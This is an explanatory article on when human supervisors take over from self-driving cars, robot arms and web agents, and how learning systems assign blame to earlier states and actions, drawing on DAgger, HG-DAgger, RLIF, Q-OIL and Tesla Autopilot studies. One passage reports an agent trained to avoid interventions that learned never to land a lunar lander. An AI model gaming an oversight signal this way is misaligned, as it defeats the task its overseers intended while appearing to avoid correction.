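# Early and late human takeovers, and which states and actions a learning system blames for them

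## What does a takeover tell a learning system?

A takeover is the moment when a person supervising a machine, such as a self-driving car, a robot arm or a software agent, takes control from it or stops it. Many research papers call this an intervention. Supervisors take over mainly to prevent damage. Researchers also use the recordings as training data, on the idea that a machine can learn from the times when someone had to step in.

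To learn from a takeover, the system has to connect it with something the machine did earlier. Timing makes this hard, because a supervisor may step in before anything has gone wrong, on foreseeing trouble, or well after a mistake, once its effects are visible. Either way, the recording shows a person taking control at some step. The system must then do credit assignment, which means deciding which earlier states and actions a later signal counts for or against.

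### States, rewards and values

The learner is an agent, a program that acts step by step. At each step it receives a state, which describes the situation, and chooses an action. For a car, the state might include its place in the lane, heading, speed and distance to the next obstacle, and the action might be a steering angle. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A reward is a number attached to a step. A designer might give -1 for a crash and 0 for everything else.

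Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that look for the policy with the largest total of future rewards. The total usually includes a discount, a factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of waiting. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as a reward now. The value of a state is the discounted total that the agent can expect from there under a stated policy:

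V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where E stands for the average over chance events. Q(s, a) is the same quantity for an agent that takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. The same state can have very different values under different policies. A car drifting towards the kerb is in little danger with a skilled driver at the wheel, and in a lot of danger with the program that caused the drift.

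### From copying an expert to taking over

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write a good one. Imitation learning uses recordings of an expert instead. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats the recordings as a list of states paired with the expert's actions. It trains the policy to predict the action from the state.

Unlike a wrong label, which has no effect on the next photograph, a wrong turn of the wheel changes where the car is a moment later. A cloned policy that steers slightly wrong soon reaches places the expert never visited, where it has no examples to copy, so it steers worse. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if the policy errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can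 grow as T²ε, where independent errors would give only Tε. For a drive of 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, independent errors would give one expected mistake, while the bound is 100, which is every step of the drive.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the expert's answers in the states that the learner itself reaches:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recording.
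2. Let that policy act, and ask the expert which action would have been right in each state it visits.
3. Add these answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole, and go back to step 2.

In the early rounds, the expert may do part of the driving. At each step, the system executes the expert's action with probability β, which decreases from round to round. Ross and colleagues found that giving the learner full control after the first round often works best.

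DAgger's guarantee depends on whether an expert could still correct the learner's mistake. With enough rounds, DAgger finds a policy whose extra cost over a drive of length T is at most about uTε. Here ε is the error rate in the states that the learner visits, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert does all the driving afterwards. If the expert could recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows at most linearly with T. If the expert could not recover, u can grow with T, and the guarantee is no better than behaviour cloning's.

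DAgger works poorly with human experts. A person who has to give the correct steering angle while the program drives gets no feedback from their own actions, and if control switches back and forth at random, the car seems to respond with a lag. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) therefore let the human decide when to switch. The policy drives until the person sees it enter an unsafe region, then the person takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. The system adds to its training data only the states and actions recorded while the person drives. Much later work on takeovers extends this method, called human-gated imitation learning, or uses it as a baseline.

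In the test, the car had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Every method began with a policy cloned from 10,000 expert actions and then collected roughly 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behaviour cloning. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision, the DAgger policy left the road once and had one collision, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. Kelly and colleagues caution that there was too little real driving to give these counts much statistical weight.

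### One drive, three supervisors

A single drive illustrates the effect of timing. A car drives itself along a lane. In steps 5 to 7 it runs close to the lane edge, which is harmless. At step 8 it makes a steering error. In steps 9 to 14 it drifts, but a correct action could still prevent a crash. From step 15 the crash is unavoidable, and it happens at step 17.

Suppose three supervisors each watch this drive on a separate occasion. Supervisor A sees the car near the edge, foresees trouble and takes over at step 7. Supervisor B notices the drift and takes over at step 10. Supervisor C takes over at step 14, the last step at which anyone can rescue the car.

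The steering at step 8 is the first error, the earliest action after which the agent, left to itself, goes on to fail. The stretch near the lane edge is a harmless precursor, a state or action that often comes before trouble but does not cause it. Step 15 is the point of no return, the step from which no action can prevent the failure. Such a step can look safe on camera. Kelly and colleagues note that some points on open road, clear of every obstacle, already lie inside what they call the region of inevitable collision.

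Takeover delay is the number of steps from the first error to the takeover, and it is negative if the takeover comes first. A takeover is anticipatory if the supervisor makes it before the agent makes the error the supervisor fears. It is reactive if the error's visible effects prompted it.

| Supervisor | Takes over at | Takeover delay | Kind | The agent's own driving in the recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
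| A | step 7 | -1 | anticipatory | steps 1 to 6, with the car near the edge from step 5 |
| B | step 10 | 2 | reactive | steps 1 to 9, with the error and one step of drift |
| C | step 14 | 6 | reactive | steps 1 to 13, with the error and five steps of drift |

A's recording contains no error because A took over before the car could make one. Only someone who knows what the car would have done at step 8 can tell that the delay was -1. If the car had been about to straighten up by itself, the takeover would have been needless, but the recording would look the same.

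The single step 8 is also a simplification, because in real tasks people often cannot name the moment when things began to go wrong. In *FailPoint-X* (2026), a benchmark built from robot failures and human takeovers, the annotator marks an interval, usually 10 to 40 frames long, from the earliest frame at which the main failure event may have begun to a frame by which it has certainly occurred. One person marked all the intervals, so the benchmark does not measure how closely two annotators would agree.

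### The signals in one takeover

The most obvious information in a takeover is the corrective actions, which are the person's steering after taking the wheel. HG-DAgger trains its policy only on these actions. It also logs how much the neural networks that make up its policy disagreed at the moment of takeover. It uses this log only to set a threshold for judging which situations are risky for the finished policy, and the threshold plays no part in training.

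The behavior a system learns from a correction depends on where the correction begins. A demonstrates a small correction from the lane edge, and C demonstrates an emergency swerve. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) describes a robot that veers off its path and whose supervisor steps in just before it hits a tree. The robot learns how to avoid hitting trees but may not learn to stay on the path. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about a safety driver who slams on the brakes right before a collision. A policy that copies the braking has learned a poor solution.

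Corrections labeled "expert" are also often no better than the actions they replace. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control of robots supervised a simulated robot on three tasks while it trained. The human's action scored higher than the robot's under a reference value function in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* that the fact that a supervisor stepped in rules something out but doesn't show what to do instead. In one of their experiments, the supervisor stops a simulated lunar lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground and so never landed, much as a car could avoid takeovers by never leaving its parking space.

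Luo and colleagues base their method on the observation that spotting a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. They assume that a person is more likely to take over when the policy acts badly, so the timing of the takeover is informative even if the person then drives poorly. This assumption works tolerably well for B, who took over two steps after the error. It fails for A, who responded to a forecast before the car had done anything bad.

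Expert Intervention Learning, a method that Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues presented in 2020, also treats the steps that the supervisor let pass as feedback. If the person left the agent alone, the method takes its driving to have been good enough. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) likewise argues that choosing not to step in is a judgement on the agent's actions. In the example, this reading is right for steps 1 to 7 but wrong for C, who let the steering error and five steps of drift pass. Expert Intervention Learning assumes that the person takes over as soon as the robot leaves the set of good-enough situations. One of the paper's reviewers doubted that real people would do so, because they are inconsistent and their idea of good enough shifts.

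### What the recording leaves out

At every step, Korkmaz and Bıyık store the state, the robot's action, the human's action if there was one, and the next state. The takeover step is easy to find because it is the first with a human action. But the recording doesn't include the supervisor's reason for taking over or mark which step prompted the takeover.

The paper's own example shows how much this omits. A robot arm moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a worktop, and the person watching grabs the controls. If the jar had been plastic, the same person might have let the arm carry on. The decision is a mental judgement that depends on what the person expects the robot to do and how bad the outcome would be. In the paper's model, it also depends on how much effort stepping in takes, and the person decides before seeing the robot's action at that step.

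Researchers who want to know why a person took over generally have to ask. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), experimenters questioned participants after each scenario, and one novice admitted that they could have acted sooner, since the robot had not moved for some time. Zhu and colleagues had supervisors grade each takeover on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash that has already happened. They chose coarse grades because people are often poor at giving exact numbers. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends logging what triggered each takeover and what the correction was for, because pulling a robot back to protect something teaches a different lesson from showing it how to finish the task.

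Without such notes, a system that learns from takeovers has to guess how far back to look, and it may look too far back or not far enough.

An early takeover can lead training to penalize harmless steps that come before an error. The agent's last steps before A's takeover are 5 and 6, when the car was near the lane edge but not in danger. If training marks those steps as bad, the agent may learn to avoid lane edges, even on narrow roads where it can't. Training doesn't mark the steering error as bad, because A took over before the agent made it.

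A late takeover can leave the first error unmarked. The steps just before C's takeover are the end of a long drift, and the error lies six steps back. A method that looks back only a few steps will miss it, and a method that treats every step without a takeover as approved will label it good driving. A successful rescue can even reinforce the error. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a robot whose grasp starts to slip, after which a person completes the lift. If training credits the success to the whole attempt, it can reinforce the grasp that needed correcting. In the driving example, C's rescue would likewise count in favour of the steering at step 8.

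## Do people take over before the trouble or after it?

How far back a learning system should look depends on how long people wait before stepping in. The evidence on this differs between cars and robot arms. In a large study of Tesla drivers, most takeovers in difficult situations came before the danger developed. In a study of people supervising a simulated robot arm, takeovers tended to come after the arm had stopped making progress.

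### Drivers of partly automated cars

Tesla's Autopilot can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take control. A disengagement is the moment when the driver or the system turns Autopilot off. Lex Fridman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) annotated 18,928 disengagements for *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*. Cameras in 21 cars filmed the driver, the cabin and the road ahead, Business Insider reported. According to Consumer Watchdog's *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say*, the car started 0.5% of the disengagements, and the rest were takeovers by a person.

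The annotators looked for "tricky situations", meaning challenging scenarios on the road, and found 8,729. Several people judged each one until they agreed on whether the driver had acted in good time. The split between the categories appears in a summary that a reader of the news site Slashdot posted, Rei, in *MIT Study*:

| How the driver acted | Share of tricky situations |
|---|---|
| Anticipatory: the driver prevented the situation from occurring | 90.6% |
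| Rapid or timely response | 4.5% |
| Other | 4.9% |
| Slow response or missed danger | 0% |

Rei gives a total of 8,682 situations, 47 fewer than the paper's abstract, but the difference has little effect on the result. People anticipated trouble about twenty times as often as they responded to it in time. Business Insider reports that the researchers counted a response as late if it took more than one second.

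These figures describe when the driver took over relative to a danger on the road, whereas takeover delay is measured from the agent's first error. In the example drive, the steering error comes at step 8, and supervisor B takes over at step 10, preventing a crash that would have happened at step 17. An annotator thinking of the crash could call that takeover anticipatory, even though it came two steps after the error. The share of takeovers that came before any error by Autopilot may therefore be well below 90.6%.

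The sample also leaves out some of the worst cases, because it includes only disengagements and not the times a driver overlooked a hazard and was lucky. This omission matters a great deal for judging whether Autopilot is safe, but less for judging what a learning system will find in its recordings, since those also include only the occasions when someone took over.

In The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, Edward Niedermeyer objected to the choice of drivers. The MIT project recruited Tesla owners through flyers, social networks and online forums, so it probably attracted enthusiasts who wanted to show the system at its best. The data contained no crashes. Niedermeyer also faulted Fridman for not seeking peer review. Fridman and colleagues cautioned that their findings do not extend to all Autopilot users and described their annotation as subjective.

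One commenter under Rei's post, who claimed to have taken part, gave a plausible account of how drivers anticipate trouble. The commenter said that Autopilot handled certain places badly, such as the crest of a rise, and that many of their disengagements happened in these places. A driver with that experience takes over because of where the car is, regardless of what it is doing.

The annotators could identify no challenging scenario in 10,199 of the disengagements, or 54%. Interviews with drivers suggest possible reasons for some of these. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and of Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a Tesla system that also drives on ordinary streets. Some drivers switched the automation off because they were in a hurry or felt like driving. One switched it off after seeing a woman with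 a dog at a corner, because the driver expected an embarrassingly clumsy turn, though not a collision.

Many drivers also described taking over before the car began a manoeuvre, because they did not trust it to handle the manoeuvre. One driver, waiting to see whether the car would turn left through a gap in oncoming traffic, was "just not willing to find out". Nordhoff and De Winter note that some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary, since nobody knows whether the car would have crashed. After another driver took over in this way, a passenger said that the car would have made the turn, although it looked frightening. These drivers were in supervisor A's position, and the people in the car could not tell whether an error had been coming.

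Drivers also described reactive takeovers, when the car jerked the steering wheel, veered towards a neighbouring car or started to run a red light. The interviews can't show how common each kind of takeover is, because they rely on memory and record reasons without counting takeovers. The participants came from online Tesla communities, and 91% were men.

In *Takeover Context Matters*, Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023) looked for the reasons in vehicle data instead. They collected 525 takeovers from eight Tesla drivers and 214 from eight drivers of Cadillacs with Super Cruise, a comparable system. They grouped the takeovers by how the car moved in the ten seconds after the driver took control, then compared the traffic and the road shortly before and after.

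The largest group of takeovers, 324 with Autopilot and 143 with Super Cruise, happened at about 63 miles per hour and involved little braking or steering. In the next group, drivers braked hard after taking over, often because they were approaching a highway exit, slow traffic or a sharp turn. Super Cruise drivers in this group who were leaving the highway reached the exit an average of 14.5 seconds after taking over, compared with 30.1 seconds in the first group.

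The remaining takeovers look more reactive. They happened at low speed, close behind another car, and drivers then accelerated or swerved. Yang and colleagues attribute these takeovers to strong braking by Super Cruise or large steering movements by Autopilot. The group contains 81 Autopilot takeovers (about 15% of all Autopilot takeovers) and 19 Super Cruise takeovers (about 9% of all Super Cruise takeovers).

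The figures roughly agree with Fridman's, but both papers draw on the same MIT driving project, so they are not independent support. All 16 of Yang's drivers were men. More fundamentally, the data do not record intentions. A driver who takes the wheel before an exit may simply want to go home. Such a takeover neither anticipates an error nor responds to one, and a system that treats it as criticism will learn that driving near exits is bad.

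Calm takeovers are common enough to have been studied on their own. In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) used 290 of them to build a statistical model of where drivers look before and after taking control on a highway. They chose takeovers that drivers started themselves in non-critical conditions, so the model describes drivers who could pick their moment and does not estimate how quickly people respond to an error.

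### How long a response takes

Most measurements of response time come from conditionally automated driving, in which the car does all the driving under certain conditions and issues a takeover request when it needs the driver's help. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in their systematic review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, define takeover time as the interval from the request to the start of manual driving. They excluded studies with other definitions because some researchers use "reaction time" for what others call "takeover time".

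*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* cites an average of about 2.72 seconds between the request to take over and the driver's first control of the car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a summary by the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV of an analysis of 129 studies, notes that takeover times vary widely. This is partly because a takeover involves several mental stages, which *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* lists as perception, cognition, decision-making and response. A driver who is already looking at the road can get through the first two much faster than one who has to look up from a phone.

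Suppose each step of the example drive lasts half a second and an alarm sounds at the steering error in step 8. A driver who needs 2.72 seconds to respond would take control about five and a half steps later, between steps 13 and 14. That is almost exactly when supervisor C takes over, with no time to spare. If the software made ten decisions a second, the same response would span 27 steps. A delay in seconds therefore has to be converted into steps using each machine's decision rate.

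The example has no alarm, so its supervisors must also notice the drift themselves. But they are already watching, and the drivers in Fridman's data apparently all responded within a second when they had to. Neither figure can safely be applied to another setting. Subtracting a typical response time makes sense only for a reactive takeover. For example, looking back five steps from A's takeover at step 7 leads to step 2, where the car was driving normally.

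Takeover requests can come too late to help. In the study behind the 2.72-second citation, one of the two real cars tested issued its request on average 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who knew this about their car would be wise to take over without waiting for the request.

### Supervisors of a robot arm

The eight participants in *Q-OIL* each worked on three tasks from a standard set of object-handling problems. They watched the simulated arm through two camera views and could take control with a three-dimensional mouse. To limit variation, the arm's starting position and the goal stayed fixed for each task. The 24 training runs included about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 steps, and people were in control for roughly 40,000 of those steps.

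To analyse when people took over, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task. They used its value functions to judge how promising each state was (V*) and how good each action was (Q*), then compared two explanations for the takeovers.

A lack of progress over several steps explained takeovers better than a bad action did. Takeovers followed stretches in which V* had stopped rising or had fallen, and this pattern held for every participant and task. If people were responding to bad actions, the robot's actions should look worse at takeovers than at other times. But the ratio of the value of the robot's action to the value of the reference policy's action in the same state was nearly identical in both cases.

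The first result is evidence against RLIF's assumption that a person takes over because the latest action was bad, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Q* is calculated as if the reference policy does everything after the robot's one action. The only reward in these tasks comes at the end, so Q* mainly reflects how many steps remain, each of which discounts the reward. If a clumsy movement wastes two steps and the discount is 0.99, the ratio is still 0.98. Individual actions will therefore have similar ratios unless one of them does damage that the reference policy can't quickly repair.

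The researchers turned the second explanation into a model of when people take over:

P(takeover at step t) = α if V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ, and β otherwise

The difference between the two values is the progress over the last k steps. If that progress is below the threshold δ, the model treats the robot as stalled and predicts a takeover with probability α, and otherwise with probability β. The researchers set α and β from how often people took over. They tried every k from 1 to 32 and thresholds from -0.5 to 0.5, and used a single setting for all tasks and people.

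The example drive shows which takeovers this model can explain. Suppose V* rises by 0.02 with each step of good driving, reaches 0.72 at step 8, and falls by 0.05 with each step of drift. Let k be 3 and δ be 0. At step 10 the value is 0.62, down from 0.70 at step 7, so the model predicts that B is likely to take over. It makes the same prediction for C at step 14. At step 7, however, the value has risen by 0.06 in three steps, so the model can explain A's takeover only by the background rate β.

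A's decision depends on what the car's own policy is about to do. V* doesn't include this, because it is calculated as if a skilled driver takes the wheel now. A measure of past progress can therefore miss foresight completely, even if people often use foresight.

The researchers also tested how well the model predicts takeovers in human data they had not used to fit it. Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that were real, and recall is the share of real takeovers that the model predicted.

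| What the prediction uses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Progress over recent steps | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Quality of the latest action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Chance, at people's overall rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Of the three, recent progress predicts takeovers best, but still poorly. More than 80% of the model's takeover predictions were wrong, and it missed about 39% of the real takeovers. Some of the missed takeovers may have been anticipatory, while others may reflect impatience or differences between people. The study provides no way to tell these cases apart.

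People's actions after taking over are an equally uncertain guide to what had gone wrong. Their corrections took an average of 3.16 times the optimal number of steps to reach the goal, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30.1% of the stretches under human control, the robot ended further from success, as measured by the reference policy. People also sometimes had a different plan from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side. The researchers think this explains much of the disagreement between the human corrections and the finished policies, which succeeded at similar rates.

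#### Testing the model on six algorithms

Researchers want a model of takeovers partly so that they can test learning methods without recruiting people each time. *Q-OIL* therefore includes a second study, in which four participants supervised six methods on two tasks, for 48 training runs in all. The methods were two versions of the paper's own algorithm and four alternatives, including HG-DAgger and RLIF. The researchers ranked the methods by final success rate, first with the human supervisors and then with each simulated supervisor in their place.

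They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. The six methods ranked in the same order with the progress-based model as with human supervisors, so every d was 0 and ρ was 1.0. The other simulated supervisors matched the human ranking less closely. For example, one that reacted to bad actions made HG-DAgger look better than it did with people.

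A perfect match is unlikely to be pure luck, since six methods can be ranked in 720 ways. But the test is small, with one ranking from four people and two tasks, and the tasks come from the same set as those originally used to study takeovers. Two of the entries are versions of one algorithm, so they are hardly separate cases. RLIF and HIL, a method that adds takeovers to the robot's ordinary training data, both failed to learn in the steps available, so their order may depend on small chance differences. Swapping one neighbouring pair would reduce ρ to 0.94.

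We also can't learn much from the ranking about when individual takeovers happen. The same model ordered the methods correctly even though it was wrong about most of the takeovers it predicted. It may be good enough for choosing an algorithm but too crude for identifying which step a particular person objected to.

#### Why the arm's supervisors waited

The difference between drivers and robot supervisors probably has a lot to do with how much harm waiting can do. A driver who waits to see whether the car will turn safely may end up in a collision, while a simulated arm that fumbles an object breaks nothing and starts afresh on the next attempt. The *Q-OIL* experiments hint at this, because for the physical robot the paper adds that the supervisor could step in when the robot was likely to fail, as well as when it was stuck.

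The protocol may have contributed too. According to the paper, participants in the simulation took over when they judged the robot's behaviour unsuccessful or its progress insufficient. If the researchers had instructed them to do this, the instruction would have encouraged them to wait for a stall and would partly explain the main finding. Eight experienced operators working with tabletop tasks are also a narrow basis for a general rule about people.

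### Interrupting software agents

A web agent is a program that operates websites for a user, for instance to book a trip. The user can stop it or take over the browser, but may do so for reasons unrelated to the agent's performance. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) is a benchmark of interruptions in which users add, revise or withdraw a requirement in the middle of a task. For example, someone who asked for a morning flight may decide to leave in the evening instead.

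When a user takes over because the request has changed, there is no first error and no takeover delay to estimate. Every click before the interruption was right for the original request, so a learning system that marks the last few clicks as bad would penalise the agent for following instructions. The driver who takes over to leave the highway at an exit is a similar case, but a web user often types the new request, which makes the system more likely to recognise the reason for the takeover.

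*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) starts from the idea that the timing of users' interventions is partly predictable. The researchers trained a model to predict it, added the model to an existing web agent, and released the agent as a browser extension called PlowPilot. The extension asks for the user's input only when the model predicts that the user is likely to intervene. The agent's earlier version confirmed with users and let them intervene at any step.

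Users rated PlowPilot 36.8% higher than the older version on average across six measures, although the part that operates the websites was the same. This is encouraging but indirect evidence about timing. The same people had used the older version in an earlier round, so practice may have raised PlowPilot's ratings, and the authors call the results preliminary. The ratings also show only that people liked where the questions came, not how long after a mistake they would have stepped in unprompted.

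Whether the agent asks for confirmation also affects when the user takes over. If it pauses before submitting a form, the user can correct a mistake before it takes effect, whereas if it submits the form without asking, the user may discover the mistake several pages later. Recordings of these two cases would need different treatment, even with the same user and the same faulty agent.

### What moves a takeover earlier or later

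Attention affects how soon a person can notice an error. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* followed 16 Tesla owners on highways with freely moving traffic. Right after switching Autopilot on, they looked down and towards the centre console more often, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. A driver who is looking away when the car begins to drift starts responding late, and may still need a second or two after looking up.

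Trust affects whether people feel they need to step in. Nordhoff and De Winter's drivers were more watchful on unfamiliar roads, and some switched the system off there before it had done anything wrong. Others tested each new software version on the same stretches of road and stopped using it if it performed badly. Fridman and colleagues suggested that their drivers stayed alert partly because they had learned Autopilot's limits and seen it fail so often. As Rei pointed out, a better system therefore gives its driver fewer reminders to pay attention. Niedermeyer likewise expected vigilance to decline with longer use.

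The same could happen while a robot is being trained. In early rounds the robot fails often, and a supervisor who expects trouble may take over at the first sign of it. After the robot has improved for several rounds, the same supervisor may relax and react only to visible mistakes. If so, a correction for delay that suited the first round would be wrong by the last round. The driving studies make this plausible, but their participants were not training a robot.

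Supervisors may also wait on purpose to see whether the agent recovers. In one *Q-OIL* task, a physical robot arm had to put a pen in a bowl. It often missed at first, then picked the pen up again and finished the task. A supervisor who stepped in after every miss would have prevented many of these recoveries. A miss that the robot can repair doesn't count as a first error, and waiting is one of the few ways to find out whether it can. But waiting also delays the takeover when the robot does need help.

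Finally, a supervisor can respond only to what they can see. Someone who watches only the car's position can't notice the steering error at step 8 until the car visibly drifts. A display of the car's planned path could reveal the error in advance, so that an attentive supervisor could take over early instead of late.

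## Which step deserves the blame?

To judge whether a learning system blames the wrong step, we first need to know which step deserves the blame, and the example drive has more than one candidate. The driving program makes a steering error at step 8. A skilled driver could easily have repaired it at step 9, and the car crashes because nobody corrects the drift over the next six steps. How to divide the blame depends on whether we assume that a skilled driver or the same program will drive after each step.

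### Bad states and bad actions

A state is bad if the prospects from it are poor, however the car got there. An action is bad if a better one was available in the same state.

Suppose that a skilled driver who takes the wheel in state 8 is certain to avoid a crash, but that the chance falls to 0.98 in state 9, 0.30 in state 14 and 0 in state 15. State 8 is good, but the action taken there is bad because it lowers the chance of avoiding a crash. State 14 is bad, but a driver who makes the best possible swerve there does nothing wrong. A learning system should therefore learn to stay out of state 14 without marking every action in it as bad, which would also discourage the swerve that might save the car.

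Researchers who can replay a task can test whether an error was recoverable. In *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026), a paper on training one language model with the help of another, the teacher model attempts the task several times from the situation before an error and several times from the situation after it. The error counts as recoverable if at least half of the attempts from after it succeed. It counts as irreversible but avoidable if at most a quarter of those attempts succeed and at least half of the attempts from before the error do. All other errors count as ambiguous.

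When the teacher is a skilled driver, the steering error at step 8 is recoverable, since 98% of attempts from state 9 succeed. The action at step 14 is ambiguous. No attempt succeeds after it, but only 30% of attempts starting just before it succeed, because the car was already in a bad state.

Pronovost and colleagues point out that an action may draw no takeover and still be bad, because it leads to states from which a takeover is unavoidable. Suppose supervisor C always takes over once the car is as far out of its lane as it is in state 14. The action at step 13 draws no takeover, but it moves the car into state 14, where C takes over.

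### Three standards

#### The first error

The simplest standard blames only the earliest action whose correction would have prevented the failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) formalize this standard for teams of language-model agents. They take a failed run, replace one mistaken action with a correct one, leave the earlier actions unchanged, and adjust the later ones so that they are correct too. If the run now succeeds, the mistake was a "decisive error". If several mistakes qualify, they blame the earliest.

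In the example, this is step 8. The definition works only if someone has already decided which actions were mistakes. Steering towards the middle of the lane at step 6, and driving well from then on, would also have prevented the crash, but the original action at step 6 was not a mistake.

Taken literally, the definition can also blame a mistake that had nothing to do with the failure. Suppose the car had wobbled at step 3 and straightened itself at step 4. Correcting the wobble and then driving perfectly to the end would avert the crash, so step 3 would be the decisive error. The annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a system for diagnosing failed agents, avoid this by separating mistakes the agent later repaired from those that caused the failure. The first error, as defined for the example drive, also excludes the wobble because the agent recovered on its own.

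*HPFA* (2026) replaces one step and then regenerates all the later steps using a fixed procedure, without assuming that they are correct. It defines the root cause as the earliest step whose replacement can rescue the result. A correction that helps only if an expert takes the later steps may therefore pass Zhang's test but fail this one.

#### Loss under best play

The other two standards measure how much each action cost, so several steps can share the blame. Give a drive without a crash a reward of 1, give a crash 0, and apply no discount. The value of a state is then the chance of avoiding a crash from there. The loss under best play is

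V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

where the star means that a skilled driver does all the driving, apart from the action a in Q*. The steering error at step 8 leads to state 9, so its loss is 1.00 − 0.98 = 0.02.

#### Loss under the agent's own policy

The third standard uses the same difference, but the agent itself does the driving afterwards:

V^π(s) − Q^π(s, a)

where π is the agent's policy. Suppose the agent makes the steering error on one drive in ten, never recovers from it by itself, and otherwise drives safely. Its chance of avoiding a crash is 0.90 in every state up to state 8, including those near the lane edge, and 0 from state 9 onwards.

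| Step | V*, skilled driver | Loss under best play | V^π, agent itself | Loss under own policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under best play, steps 13 and 14 receive 60% of the blame and the steering error receives 2%. A skilled driver could have corrected the error with almost no risk, so it barely reduced the chance of avoiding a crash, but each later step without a correction reduced that chance further. Under the agent's own policy, the error receives all the blame, because the crash is certain once the agent has made it and no later action makes it more likely.

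*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies the own-policy standard to coding agents. It classifies a failure as a "cliff" if one step accounts for at least half of the total loss and as "erosion" otherwise. Under this rule, the example drive is a cliff by the own-policy figures but erosion by the best-play figures, where the largest share for any step is 30%. The same recording can therefore show a sudden failure or a gradual one, depending on the standard.

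The own-policy standard assigns no blame to an error the agent always makes. If the agent made the steering error on every drive, its chance of success would be 0 from step 1, and no action could reduce it further. Shen and colleagues therefore treat a task as "doomed" if the agent solves it in no more than one attempt in eight, and do not look for a decisive step. The best-play losses would stay the same, because they don't depend on how often the agent makes the error.

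### Where one correction helps most

A supervisor who can make only one correction has to choose when to use it. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) work out the answer in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, a study in which a computer may overrule a chess player's move. The gain from playing move a in position s is

Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

where π is now the player's own way of playing. The best correction is the move with the largest Q^π, at the point in the game where the gain is largest.

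If the computer makes only one move and the player makes all the others, the outcome depends on how well the player handles the position that follows. A move that is best for a world champion may lead a beginner into complications and a quick defeat.

To apply the formula to the drive, suppose that one correct action brings the car back on course with the probability in the V* column, and that the agent then finishes safely. Correcting the car in state 8 gains only 0.10, because the agent would have steered properly on nine drives out of ten. The gain is 0.98 in state 9, then falls to 0.95 by step 10 and 0.30 by step 14. A supervisor who is watching live and can make only one correction should therefore wait for the error and then act immediately.

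Someone reviewing the recording already knows what the agent did at step 8. For that person, the gain from replacing the action is 1.00 minus the 0 that followed, which is slightly more than the gain at step 9. The best moment to correct an agent live can therefore differ from the best step to blame afterwards.

Narayanan and colleagues tested the idea with a model, trained on 256 million positions from online games, that predicts how a player of a given rating will move and how the game will end. They compared the move it judged best for that player with the one Stockfish chose, a chess program far stronger than any human. In simulated games, the player-specific move raised the win rate by over 2% for near-beginners rated 800 and by about 0.3% for strong players rated 2400. The test favoured the player-specific moves, since the model that chose them also played out the games.

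The researchers also had 20 people play 600 games, each starting just after a move by the model, by Stockfish or by a human. The model's player-specific moves worked significantly better than either alternative for players rated below 2000, but no better than Stockfish's for the strongest players. The researchers chose positions where they expected a difference of at least 20 percentage points, so the experiment supports the principle but doesn't show how much it would help in an ordinary game.

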